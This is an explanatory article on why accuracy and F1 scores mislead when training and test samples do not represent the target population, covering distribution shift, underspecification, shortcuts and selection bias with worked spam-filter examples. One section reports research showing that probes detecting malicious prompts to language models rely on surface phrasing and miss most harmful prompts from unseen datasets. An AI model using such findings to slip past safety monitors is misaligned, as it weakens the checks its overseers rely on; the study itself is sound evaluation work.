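# Accuracy and F1 scores when the training and test samples do not represent the target population

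## What an accuracy or F1 score says, and about whom

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes. For example, a spam filter separates spam from legitimate e-mail, and a screening test separates people who probably have a disease from those who probably do not. To test a classifier, its developers run it on cases whose correct class, called the label, they already know, and count the mistakes. Accuracy and the F1 score are two standard ways to turn those counts into a number between 0 and 1.

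Accuracy and F1 scores are calculated on cases with known labels, but they are useful as forecasts of how a classifier will do on other cases. Those forecasts need a stated scope, called the target population. It consists of all the cases on which people will use the model for a stated purpose, in a stated place and period. A sample represents that population if its mix of inputs and labels matches the population's, apart from chance differences, or if weights can make them match. A score from a representative sample applies to the target population, within sampling error. A score from any other sample may not, and readers can't tell from the score alone whether it does.

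### From four counts to a score

Suppose a firm builds a spam filter and tests it on 1,000 messages that its staff have sorted by hand. Spam is the positive class, which the filter should catch. The counts below come from a worked example by Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, and the e-mails are an illustration.

| | Filter flags it | Filter lets it through | Total |
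|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 80 true positives (TP) | 20 false negatives (FN) | 100 |
| Legitimate | 90 false positives (FP) | 810 true negatives (TN) | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Six quantities follow from the table.

- Prevalence is the share of cases that truly belong to the positive class: (TP + FN) / all = 100 / 1,000 = 0.10.
- Accuracy is the share of all cases that the filter gets right: (TP + TN) / all = 890 / 1,000 = 0.89.
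- Recall, also called the true positive rate or sensitivity, is the share of truly positive cases that the filter flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 80 / 100 = 0.80.
- The false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that the filter flags: FP / (FP + TN) = 90 / 900 = 0.10.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive: TP / (TP + FP) = 80 / 170 = 0.47.
- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which simplifies to 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 160 / 270 = 0.59.

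A filter that never flags anything would have an accuracy of 0.90 on these messages, which is higher than 0.89, because 900 of the 1,000 are legitimate. Its recall and F1 score would both be zero. This is the usual argument for F1 when the positive class is rare. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the lower of the two, so a classifier can't get a good F1 by doing well on one and badly on the other.

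The F1 formula leaves out true negatives. When Baygin and colleagues held the other three counts fixed and raised the true negatives from 0 to 10,000, accuracy rose from 0.818 to 0.998 while F1 stayed at 0.900. They also swapped which class counted as positive in one table, and F1 went from 0.727 to 0.984 with every prediction unchanged, so an F1 score is close to meaningless unless the positive class is named.

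Recall and the false positive rate each use messages from only one true class. Accuracy, precision and F1 use both, so they generally change with prevalence even when the filter's recall and false positive rate stay the same.

### The population behind the number

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives an example of how much the choice of test cases matters. A developer promises a German customer that a system for telling cats from dogs will be right 90% of the time. The system recognises about 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. The customer hires two experienced testers, who pick 1,000 images each. One picks 900 cats and 100 dogs, which should give an accuracy of about 94%. The other picks 100 cats and 900 dogs and should get about 86%. The promise therefore holds for one tester and fails for the other, though both calculate accuracy correctly. Only the accuracy on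 a random sample of photographs of cats and dogs in Germany is relevant to what the customer bought. A sample of 1,000 would contain roughly 571 cats and 429 dogs, which gives an accuracy of 90.7%.

A test score is a statistical estimate. Lam, Gopal and Qian (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score*, state the assumption that the test cases and future cases come from the same distribution. Under that assumption, the F1 score on the test set estimates the F1 score for the whole target population, as a poll estimates a vote. If the distributions differ, the score instead estimates performance on the population the test cases came from.

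The same ambiguity affects tests of large language models. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which concerns the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which concerns the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because chance also affects which questions are in the test. Among the 22 models NIST examined, some pairs may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Even generalized accuracy applies only to questions like those in the benchmark, and the questions people actually ask a model may differ from these.

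### What a random split tests

Training adjusts a classifier to a set of labelled cases, the training set, and the training error is the share of those cases that it still gets wrong. Developers want a low error over the entire population, but they can't compute that, so they minimise the average loss on the training set and hope that it approximates the average loss over the population. A flexible enough model can memorise its training cases, so a training error of zero is weak evidence of a low error over the population.

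To check for memorising, developers keep some labelled cases out of training as a held-out test set, which they usually draw at random from the same collection. Many also set aside a validation set to choose settings such as the decision threshold, the score above which the filter labels a message as spam. A good score on the test set is evidence that the filter works on messages it was not trained on, provided they come from the same collection.

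The second step leads from the collection to the target population. A random split can't test this step because it spreads the collection's peculiarities evenly over the training and test sets. If the firm collected no mail from its sales department, neither set has any, and the test score can't be used to detect the gap. Camacho (2025) explains in *A Set of Rules for Model Validation* that when the data arrive as a single block, the test set is independent of everything the analyst does after the split, but it shares with the training set everything that happened before, including how the data came about. His example is genomics, where people of European ancestry dominate many datasets. The training and test sets are then incomplete in the same way, which inflates the apparent performance.

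*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a more drastic case. A startup was developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. It had samples from patients, but healthy older men were harder to recruit, so it used blood from university students instead. When the startup asked for help, it was told that a classifier could easily separate the two groups with near-perfect accuracy. The groups differed in age, hormone levels, diet, exercise and alcohol consumption, none of which would separate sick from healthy among the test's real patients. A test set split at random from the same samples would still have shown near-perfect accuracy.

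In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) measured the gap for classifiers that use a smartphone's magnetic sensor to work out where in a mine a person is. On matched configurations, the random split overstated performance by 0.14 compared with a test on phones absent from training, and by 0.41 compared with a test on people absent from training. Part of the gap comes from the first step, since overlapping stretches of one recording ended up in both the training and test sets. Mines are also an unusually hard setting, with a signal about as large as the sensor's error, so the size of the gap will not carry over to spam filters. Platte and colleagues treat the random split as an upper bound, which is a sensible default, though Camacho notes that a mismatch can also, less often, make a model look worse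 than it is.

### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the population the data came from and the target population. Here x is the input (the text of a message) and y is its label. P(x) is how common each input is, P(y) is how common each label is, and P(y | x) is the chance of a label given the input. Researchers had used the terms for shift inconsistently. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) distinguished three main kinds, illustrated below with the spam filter.

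- Covariate shift: P(x) differs and P(y | x) stays the same. The firm installs the filter in its legal department, where messages are longer and more formal, though anyone would still sort each message the same way.
- Label shift: P(y) differs and P(x | y), the look of the messages within each class, stays the same. A leaked address list raises spam from 10% to 40% of the mail, while spam and legitimate messages each look as they did before.
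- Concept shift: P(y | x) differs. The marketing team wants the trade newsletters that everyone else in the firm reports as spam.

Other writers call label shift "prior probability shift" or "target shift", and Moreno-Torres and colleagues found conflicting definitions of covariate shift. They reserve covariate shift for problems where the input determines the label, and label shift for problems where the label causes the input, as a disease causes its symptoms. This distinction helps in judging which assumption is plausible, even for those who use the terms more loosely.

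A real case can involve more than one kind of shift. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues set such mixtures aside because they considered them rarer and, at the time, impossible to solve. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports the view that assuming covariate shift alone or label shift alone is too narrow for common tasks, and it develops a model that allows for both at once. Label shift also changes the mix of inputs, since more spam means more messages that look like spam. A changed mix of inputs is therefore not enough to tell which kind of shift has occurred.

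Concept shift can occur without any change in the inputs. Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme example, in which every cat is now labelled "dog" and every dog "cat", while the pictures stay the same. Unlabelled data can't reveal this change, so detecting it requires labels from the target population.

### Why a score may not hold

If the filter does worse on the target population than on its test, chance may be the whole explanation. For an accuracy of 0.95, Baygin and colleagues computed 95% intervals of 0.835 to 0.986 with 40 test cases, 0.924 to 0.967 with 400, and 0.943 to 0.956 with 4,000. F1 is usually less precise than accuracy because it is calculated only from the true positives, false positives and false negatives, which make up 190 of the firm's 1,000 messages. By one of the methods that Lam and colleagues propose, the firm's F1 score of 0.59 has an interval of about 0.52 to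 0.66, whereas its accuracy of 0.89 has a margin of error of about two percentage points. More test cases from the same source would narrow these intervals.

If a sample doesn't represent the target population, making it larger only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number. Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 e-mails that researchers have used for decades, shows how such a sample can arise unintentionally. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Spambase* (1999), the spam came from a postmaster and from individuals who had filed it, while the legitimate mail came from filed work and personal messages. As a result, the area code 650 and the word "george", the first name of one of the dataset's four creators, mark a message as legitimate. Typical classifiers get about 7% of the collection wrong, which may be a fair estimate for a filter used on those people's own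 mail. According to the dataset's documentation, a general-purpose filter would need those clues hidden or a much wider collection of legitimate mail.

The kind of shift a biased sample produces depends on how its cases were selected. Moreno-Torres and colleagues represent selection with a variable that equals 1 for every case that enters the sample. If this variable depends on neither the input nor the label, there is no shift. If it depends only on the input, as when only some departments volunteer their mail, covariate shift can occur. If it depends only on the label, as when collectors take equal numbers of spam and legitimate messages, label shift can occur. If it depends on both, any kind of shift can occur, alone or with others.

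Sometimes the sample represented the target population when it was drawn, but the population has since changed. In *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2009) open with a spam filter that took a few years to build, and ask whether it will still work now that the spam has changed. The problem is especially bad for spam because spammers adapt to the filter. The old score was correct for the email of its time, and the remedy is to keep measuring the filter on current email.

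Of these causes, the unrepresentative sample is the hardest to notice from inside the data. The interval can be narrow and the held-out score high, and both will stay that way for as long as the test cases come from the same place. An evaluator who suspects one has these questions to answer, in this order:

1. How can a model with no training errors and a good held-out score do worse as more representative data arrives?
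2. Where does the sample differ from the target population?
3. What would accuracy and F1 be at the target's own mix of classes?
4. Which way of splitting the data makes the test resemble real use?
5. What does the model score on a labelled sample from the target, and how many labels does that take?
6. What can one still estimate or monitor when labels come late or never?
7. How much trust does the evidence behind each of these steps deserve?

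## How a model with no training errors can score worse as representative data arrives

Researchers who report an accuracy or F1 score assume that the training and test samples represent the target population, according to Cheng, Varshney and Liu (2021) in *Socially Responsible AI Algorithms*, a survey of the ways AI systems go wrong. If the samples don't, they write, a model can reach zero training error and perform well on early test data, then score worse as more data arrives, because the learned model is not the true one. The survey illustrates this with a drawing of a learned model and a true one, credited to the slides of Lise Getoor's keynote at the 2019 IEEE Big Data conference. A drawing can show that the pattern is possible, but not how often it occurs or how large the drop is.

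The word "deteriorate" is also misleading, as a small example with numbers shows.

### A filter that has seen only short messages

Suppose the spam filter looks at one thing, the length x of a message in thousands of characters. In the target population x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. Messages between 0.5 and 1.5 are spam, and shorter and longer ones are legitimate. The staff who sorted the training messages by hand picked only short ones, with x between 0 and 1. The learning algorithm looks for a single threshold and finds the rule "spam if longer than 0.5". (With a finite sample the threshold would land near 0.5 and not exactly on it, which the example ignores.)

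| Length x | Share of target population | True label | Filter's decision | Outcome | In the sample? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 25% | legitimate | lets it through | true negative | yes |
| 0.5 to 1 | 25% | spam | flags it | true positive | yes |
| 1 to 1.5 | 25% | spam | flags it | true positive | no |
| 1.5 to 2 | 25% | legitimate | flags it | false positive | no |

The rule makes no errors on the sample. It also makes none on a held-out test set, because a random split of short messages gives a test set of short messages. Its accuracy on the target population is 0.75. Its recall there is 1 and its precision is 0.50 / 0.75 = 0.67, so its F1 score is 0.80.

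This is pure covariate shift, because the mix of message lengths differs between the sample and the target population, but any given length has the same label in both. Half of the messages are spam in both, so an evaluator who compared only the class shares would miss the shift.

Suppose the firm keeps a running score. The first 1,000 test messages come from the sampled range, and the filter classifies all of them correctly. The next m messages come from the target population, and the filter classifies about 75% of them correctly. The running accuracy is then (1,000 + 0.75m) / (1,000 + m), and the running F1 score is (1,000 + m) / (1,000 + 1.25m).

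| Target messages so far (m) | Running accuracy | Running F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 100 | 0.977 | 0.978 |
| 1,000 | 0.875 | 0.889 |
| 9,000 | 0.775 | 0.816 |
| no limit | 0.750 | 0.800 |

The filter is the same in every row. Its accuracy on the target population was already 0.75 when the firm installed it, but the running score took thousands of messages to approach that figure. The early messages still inflate the running score after 9,000 later ones. A score computed only on recent messages would have dropped at once, so the choice between the two scores also matters for monitoring.

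A falling score can also mean that spammers have adapted to the filter, in which case the old score was right when the firm measured it. In the example, the old score was never right for the target population, and data from the same period would have shown this if it had included long messages. The firm could distinguish the two causes by splitting its results by length, because accuracy on messages shorter than 1 stays at 1.00 throughout, while accuracy on longer ones is 0.50 from the start.

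### What retraining repairs

Retraining the filter on a representative sample does not improve it if the firm keeps the same kind of rule. A threshold of 0.5 misclassifies 25% of the target population. A lower threshold flags more short legitimate messages, and a higher one misses spam. The reverse rule, which flags everything below a threshold, does best at 1.5 and also misclassifies 25%. The firm therefore ends up with the filter it already had, but the training error rises from 0 to 25%. The higher figure is more useful because it describes the population the filter works on.

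A filter that can flag an interval of lengths could reach zero error on the target population only if trained on messages from the whole range. On the original sample, every rule of the form "spam if between 0.5 and b" with b at least 1 has perfect training and held-out scores. The target accuracy of such a rule is 1 − |b − 1.5| / 2, which is 0.75 for b = 1, 1.00 for b = 1.5 and 0.75 again for b = 2. If rules may have any shape, one with the same perfect scores flags messages from 0.5 to 1 and from 1.5 to 2, and misclassifies half of the target population.

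The firm therefore needs both a more flexible rule and data from the missing range. Messages below 1 cannot show that the threshold rule is wrong, however many the firm collects, but one correctly labelled legitimate message with x = 1.8 is enough.

### Rules that agree on the sample and disagree elsewhere

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models with about equally good held-out scores. The model it returns then depends on arbitrary details, such as the random numbers that set the starting weights.

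The simplest example D'Amour and colleagues give is an epidemic. Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts can be used to estimate this growth rate, but not β or D separately. A transmission rate of 0.50 a day with four infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.25 a day, and so does a transmission rate of 0.35 with ten infectious days. D'Amour and colleagues show two such models that fit the early data identically but predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude. Both models have the correct form and the data are free of the usual complications, but the data come from the part of the epidemic where the models agree.

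To test whether this happens in practice, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the photograph collection ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes all the random choices in training. They scored almost the same on the ordinary ImageNet test, with a mean accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, their mean accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary test did not reliably predict which copies would do better on the pixelated images.

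The spread was smaller on some other test sets, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points on brightened images and 0.2 on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings. Copies with similar average accuracy can still behave differently. Two copies picked at random gave different answers on 16% of the ImageNet test images and on 51% of the ObjectNet images. All 50 copies lost roughly 56 points on pixelated images, and no choice of seed would have avoided most of that loss. Underspecification explains why the copies differ but not the loss they share.

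The effect also appears in newer models. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compares six training runs of a speech recognition model that differ only in their seeds. On held-out recordings from the collection used for training, the runs' word error rates differ by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a different collection, they differ by up to 8.57 points, and the run that scores best on the held-out recordings scores worst. Even this small sample shows that choosing the model with the best held-out score can mean choosing the worst one for other speakers.

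This also affects comparisons between models. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds seed-to-seed variation to simulated comparisons of medical imaging models, which raises the amount of evidence researchers need to claim that one model beats another.

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, conclude that one can't use held-out performance to select a model for shifted data without further assumptions. In their example, birds always appear in front of natural scenery and cars always appear in cities, so a model can label the pictures correctly from either the object or the background. Ensuring that it recognises a bird in a street requires more information, either knowledge about the task or more varied data. To test whether a dataset lacks this information, they suggest training several models on it and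 pushing them to rely on different features. If several do equally well on held-out data, the data don't determine which features matter.

### Shortcuts

The scenery behind the birds is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the sample but not in the target population. Here, a model that uses the shortcut and one that ignores it get equal held-out scores. The problem is worse when the model that uses the shortcut scores higher.

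D'Amour and colleagues cite a system for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had marked the lesions they judged to be cancerous, and they may have based those judgments on information that wasn't in the image. The ink helped the system predict the label, both in training and on held-out images from the same clinics. It would not help in a clinic where the system is used before a doctor has decided what to mark. The word "george" in the Spambase collection works the same way.

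If two models tie on held-out data, training may happen to return the better one. But if relying on a shortcut raises the held-out score, a developer who tunes the model to maximise that score will move steadily towards the shortcut, and training more copies with different seeds will not help.

### A limit on how bad it can get

Learning theory can put a ceiling on the target error. The best-known result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Let S be the population the sample came from, T the target population, and h a rule from some class of rules, such as all single thresholds. Then:

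error on T ≤ error on S + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Each term has a definite meaning, and the spam example gives it a value.

- The error on S is what an ordinary held-out test estimates. For the threshold rule it is 0.
- The divergence d(S, T) measures how differently two rules from the class can disagree in the two populations. Take any two rules, find the share of cases on which they disagree in S and in T, and subtract. The divergence is twice the largest difference that any pair produces. Thresholds at 1 and at 2 never disagree on the short messages and disagree on half of the target population, so d = 2 × 0.5 = 1, and half of that is 0.5.
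- The last term, λ, is the lowest total error that a single rule in the class can have on the two populations together. The best threshold is 0.5, with an error of 0 on S and 0.25 on T, so λ = 0.25.

The ceiling is therefore 0 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. The true error is 0.25, so the bound holds but is very loose. For rules that can flag intervals, λ falls to 0 and the ceiling falls to 0.5. The filter that flags messages from 0.5 to 1 and from 1.5 to 2 has an error of 0.5, so no lower ceiling would hold for a class of rules that includes it.

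An evaluator has to estimate d from samples of unlabelled cases, which adds the term 4 × √((2v ln(2u) + ln(2/δ)) / u) to the bound. Here u is the number of unlabelled cases from each population, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and v is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of rules is, which equals 1 for single thresholds. With 1,000 cases from each population and δ = 0.05, the extra term is about 0.55. The total then exceeds 1, so the bound is uninformative. With 100,000 cases the term shrinks to about 0.07. Neural networks are far more flexible than a threshold and need correspondingly more data, so this formula is unlikely to give most evaluators a useful bound.

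The bound is useful because it separates the divergence, which an evaluator can estimate from unlabelled messages, from λ, which requires labels because it depends on the correct answers in the target population. Ben-David and colleagues give the example of a spam filter that moves from existing users to a new one, and they assume that users generally agree about what spam is. If users disagree, which is a form of concept shift, λ may be large even though the mail looks the same.

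The bound is also only an upper limit on the error, so a large divergence is a reason to collect labels but doesn't show that the model fails. Suppose that all messages longer than 0.5 were spam, including the very long ones. The divergence would still be 1, but the filter would classify every message in the target population correctly.

### Whether the perfect fit is to blame

The example does not show that zero training error is a bad sign. If the staff had mislabelled 5% of the short messages at random, the training error would have been about 5%, but the best threshold would still have been 0.5, and the filter would have been just as wrong about long messages.

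A model can fit even the noise in its training labels and still predict well, which statisticians call benign overfitting. Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, study it in linear regression, where the model predicts a number as a weighted sum of input features. With more features than training cases, infinitely many sets of weights reproduce every training label exactly. The minimum-norm interpolator is the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

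The model's overfitting is benign only if the inputs vary strongly in a few directions, which carry the signal, and weakly in a very large number of others. The model then spreads the noise it has memorised over the weak directions, where it has little effect on predictions for new cases. Let n be the number of training cases, k the number of strong directions, and R the effective number of weak ones. If sᵢ is the variance of the inputs in weak direction i, then R = (Σsᵢ)² / Σsᵢ², which equals the number of weak directions when all the sᵢ are equal. Up to constant factors, the error caused by noise is k/n + n/R, so benign overfitting requires n to be much larger than k and much smaller than R.

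If the variance of the inputs in the target population is α times the training variance in the strong directions and β times in the weak ones, the error becomes roughly αk/n + βn/R. With the invented values n = 1,000, k = 10 and R = 100,000, the error without shift is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. If the variance in the weak directions is ten times as large in the target population, the error rises to 0.11. With R = 10 million, the same shift raises it only from 0.0101 to 0.011. A very large number of weak directions therefore protects the model against shifts in those directions, but not in the strong ones. A tenfold increase in variance in the strong directions multiplies the first term of the error by ten, whatever R is.

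Under the formula, a shift can also help if α or β is below 1. Mallinar and colleagues found such shifts in a two-class version of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Linear models that fitted their training images perfectly did better on the test images after blurring, which removes variation in the weak directions. They did worse on the test images after noise was added, which increases that variation.

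Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, drop this analysis's requirement that the inputs vary along the same set of directions in both populations. They study ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights and includes the minimum-norm interpolator as a special case. Overfitting remains benign under the shift if the change in the strong directions stays within a constant factor and the overall variation in the weak directions is not much larger in the target population than in the source. How that variation is distributed among the weak directions matters in the source population but not in the target.

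Ridge regression can improve slowly with more data when the target population varies a great deal in directions that varied little in the training sample. Tang and colleagues construct a case in which its excess error shrinks no faster than 1/√n, whatever the penalty. Principal component regression, which finds the directions in which the sample varies most and ignores the rest, reaches 1/n in the same case because the signal lies entirely in those directions. A hundred times more training data would cut its excess error by a factor of about 100, and that of ridge regression by a factor of about 10 at best. Simulations by Tang and colleagues closely matched these rates.

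The objection is right that an evaluator can learn little from zero training error alone, but it is much less reassuring about unrepresentative samples. The results of Tang and colleagues assume that the true relation is linear and the same in both populations, so a model that learns it in one has also learned it for the other. In the spam example, the model fails because the relation that fits short messages is wrong for long ones. Mallinar and colleagues allow the true weights to differ between populations, and the difference adds an error term that doesn't shrink with more cases from the source. *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression* (2025) reaches a harsher result for linear models in which one direction of the inputs dominates. If the outcome's dependence on that direction changes between training and testing, overfitting becomes catastrophic once the direction is dominant enough.

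It is also uncertain whether the theory for linear models applies to neural networks. In experiments by Mallinar and colleagues, networks behaved like the linear interpolator when the inputs had more dimensions than there were training cases, but not when they had fewer, regardless of the number of parameters in the network. Most practical deep learning uses many parameters but fewer input dimensions than training cases, which is the condition under which the theory did not carry over.

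### Near-perfect scores for detecting malicious prompts

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured large gaps in scores in *False Sense of Security*. They tested how well probes, small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input, separate malicious prompts from benign ones. Earlier researchers had reported near-perfect accuracy for such probes, usually on held-out prompts from the same datasets used for training.

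Wang and colleagues took the activations at the last word fragment of every prompt in seven language models with between 4 billion and 72 billion parameters. For each model, they trained a support vector machine, a standard linear-style classifier, on these activations. The benign training prompts came from Alpaca and the malicious ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, with at most 500 prompts from each dataset. They tested the classifiers first on a held-out 20% of the same data, then on three other datasets: HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain only malicious prompts, and Dolly, which contains only benign ones. *When Benchmarks Lie*, a 2026 paper on similar classifiers, also tests across datasets, holding out one whole dataset at a time.

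On an unseen dataset with only malicious prompts, accuracy equals recall because there are no negatives. On one with only benign prompts, accuracy is one minus the false positive rate. The table gives the range across the seven models.

| Malicious training data | Accuracy on held-out prompts | Recall on HarmBench | Recall on AdvBench | Share of Dolly correctly passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% | 79.2–87.6% |
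| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 0.0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% | 89.0–95.2% |

Every probe scored above 98% on the familiar data but missed more than half of the malicious prompts in an unseen dataset. One caught none of the HarmBench prompts, so its F1 score is zero however many benign prompts the test includes. Using larger language models did not consistently improve the results. The results on benign prompts look good only because the probes passed most unfamiliar prompts, whether benign or malicious, so a test with mostly benign prompts would have hidden the failure.

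Several further tests suggest that the probes relied on shortcuts. Wang and colleagues trained a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences, on the same datasets. Its held-out accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. A high held-out score was therefore no evidence that the probes did more than pick up on surface wording, though this doesn't prove that they relied on it.

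The researchers then had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o rewrite malicious prompts into harmless ones with the same grammar, such as changing a question about making a bomb to one about making bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of the rewritten prompts correctly. The paper is inconsistent about which answer counts as correct, but its next test makes sense only if the answer is "benign", so the probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing of the harmless prompts, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. The probes had evidently learned to detect phrasing common in the malicious training data. They also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in the XSTest dataset, which are harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

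A better rule, based on whether a prompt was harmful, was available. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the language models whether a prompt was harmful, the models answered correctly for at least 96.5% of the prompts in each of four datasets, including HarmBench and AdvBench. The probes' training data did not distinguish this rule from rules based on phrasing.

The decision threshold may account for part of the collapse. Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a single threshold, and a probe can have very low recall there while still scoring malicious prompts higher than benign ones. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) offers some support for this explanation, finding that a threshold set on one dataset does not transfer to another. Its probes clearly beat a classifier based on words alone on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching,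 but much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts, where the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that merely sounded harmful. A new threshold could therefore recover some of the lost recall, but choosing one requires labelled prompts from the population where the probe will be used.

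## Comparing the sample with the target population

The probes for malicious prompts failed on datasets that other people had built differently. An evaluator can look for such differences before scoring a model. This requires a written description of the target population, an account of how each case got into the sample, and some unlabelled cases from the target population for comparison.

### Tracing how a case gets into the sample

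The description should specify the unit, the place, the period and any filters that run before the model. For the firm with the spam filter, it might read as follows.

- Unit: one message delivered to one mailbox. If the unit were a mailing, ten thousand copies of an advertisement would count once.
- Place: all of the firm's mailboxes, including shared ones.
- Period: the coming twelve months.
- Earlier filters: the mail server already rejects everything from a list of known spammers, so the model never sees those messages and they are outside the target population.

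If a spam filter's test set includes messages that earlier filters reject, the test set will contain a lot of easy spam, and the filter's recall will probably be higher there than on the mail that actually reaches it.

The evaluator then follows messages from the population into the dataset and notes which ones drop out at each step.

| Step | Messages that drop out | Inclusion depends on |
|---|---|---|
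| Some departments volunteer their mail | everything sent to the other departments | input |
| Staff delete messages before the firm collects them | mostly spam with an obvious subject line | input and label |
| Two people sort each message, and the firm discards those they disagree about | borderline messages | mainly input |
| The firm keeps equal numbers of spam and legitimate messages | most legitimate messages | label |

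A message enters the sample only if it passes every step, so its chance of inclusion is the product of its chances at each step. If even one step depends on both the input and the label, the whole selection usually does too.

### What each kind of selection does to the data

Let s(x, y) be the selection probability P(included | x, y), the chance that a case with input x and label y ends up in the sample. By Bayes' rule, the sample has the distribution

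P(x, y | included) = P(x, y) × s(x, y) / P(included).

For two classes, the sample's odds of the positive class at a given input x are therefore the population's odds multiplied by s(x, 1) / s(x, 0). This is why selection by input, by label or by both leads to the shifts described earlier.

If s depends only on x, the ratio is 1, so P(y | x) is unchanged and the result is covariate shift. Weighting each case by 1 / s(x) restores the population's mix of cases.

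If the selection probability s depends only on the class y, it cancels within each class, so P(x | y) is unchanged and the result is label shift. Weighting the classes can then restore the class proportions of the target population.

If s depends on both x and y, then P(y | x) and P(x | y) generally both change, and neither correction is valid. Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 messages contain a link. Of those, 800 are spam, and 200 of the 8,000 messages without a link are also spam. The table shows three ways of sampling from the 10,000 messages.

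| | Spam among all messages | Spam among messages with a link | Links among spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target population | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| Keep 50% of messages with a link, 10% of the rest | 23% | 40% | 95% |
| Keep all spam, 10% of legitimate messages | 53% | 87% | 80% |
| Keep 50% of spam with a link, 10% of everything else | 32% | 77% | 95% |

The first sample preserves the share of messages with a link that are spam, and the second preserves the share of spam messages that have a link. The third preserves neither, and could arise if staff mostly report spam that contains a link. We can use the third sample to score a crude filter that flags every message with a link.

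| Estimate | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| True value in the target population | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Sample as collected | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Sample weighted to the target's share of links | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Sample weighted to the target's share of spam | 0.88 | 0.60 |

Weighting by links moves the accuracy further from its true value. Weighting by class comes closer here, but still overstates both accuracy and F1. The firm could recover the correct scores by weighting each message by 1 / s(x, y), but to know s(x, y) for every kind of message, it would have to know how often staff overlook each type of spam.

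No weighting helps where s is zero. A firm that collected only short messages has no long ones to give more weight to.

### Why a larger sample doesn't cure selection

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error of a sample average. Accuracy is an average too, if each case counts 1 when the model classifies it correctly and 0 when it doesn't. Applied to accuracy, the formula is

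sample accuracy − target accuracy = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ.

Here f is the fraction of the target population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of correctness, which equals √(A(1 − A)), where A is the accuracy on the target population. The correlation between being in the sample and being classified correctly, across the whole population, is ρ. The formula is only an algebraic rearrangement of the error, so it holds however the sample arose, provided the recorded labels are right.

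Suppose the target population has 1,000,000 messages, the test set has 10,000 of them, the true accuracy is 0.80 and ρ is 0.02. Then f = 0.01, √(0.99 / 0.01) = 9.95 and σ = 0.40, so the error is 0.02 × 9.95 × 0.40 = 0.08. The accuracy measured on the test set is therefore about 0.88, and the usual 95% interval, 0.88 ± 0.006, lies well above the true value of 0.80.

Meng also converts the error into an effective sample size, the number of randomly drawn cases that would give the same mean squared error. It is approximately f / (1 − f) / ρ². Here that is 0.0101 / 0.0004, or about 25, so the 10,000 labels give about the same mean squared error as labels on 25 random messages.

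In this example, a correlation of 0.02 is larger than it sounds. Messages the filter gets right had a 1.1% chance of entering the test set, while messages it gets wrong had a 0.6% chance. Because the test set is such a small fraction of all messages, the correlation can't exceed 0.05 even if the filter gets every test message right. Discarding messages that two people sorted differently could plausibly be enough to favor easy cases this much.

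If the firm collects ten times as many messages with the same preference for easy ones, the sample accuracy stays at 0.88. The correlation rises to about 0.07, the effective sample size stays at 25, and the margin of error shrinks to 0.002. Meng uses the term "big data paradox" for cases like this, where more data makes people more confident in a wrong answer.

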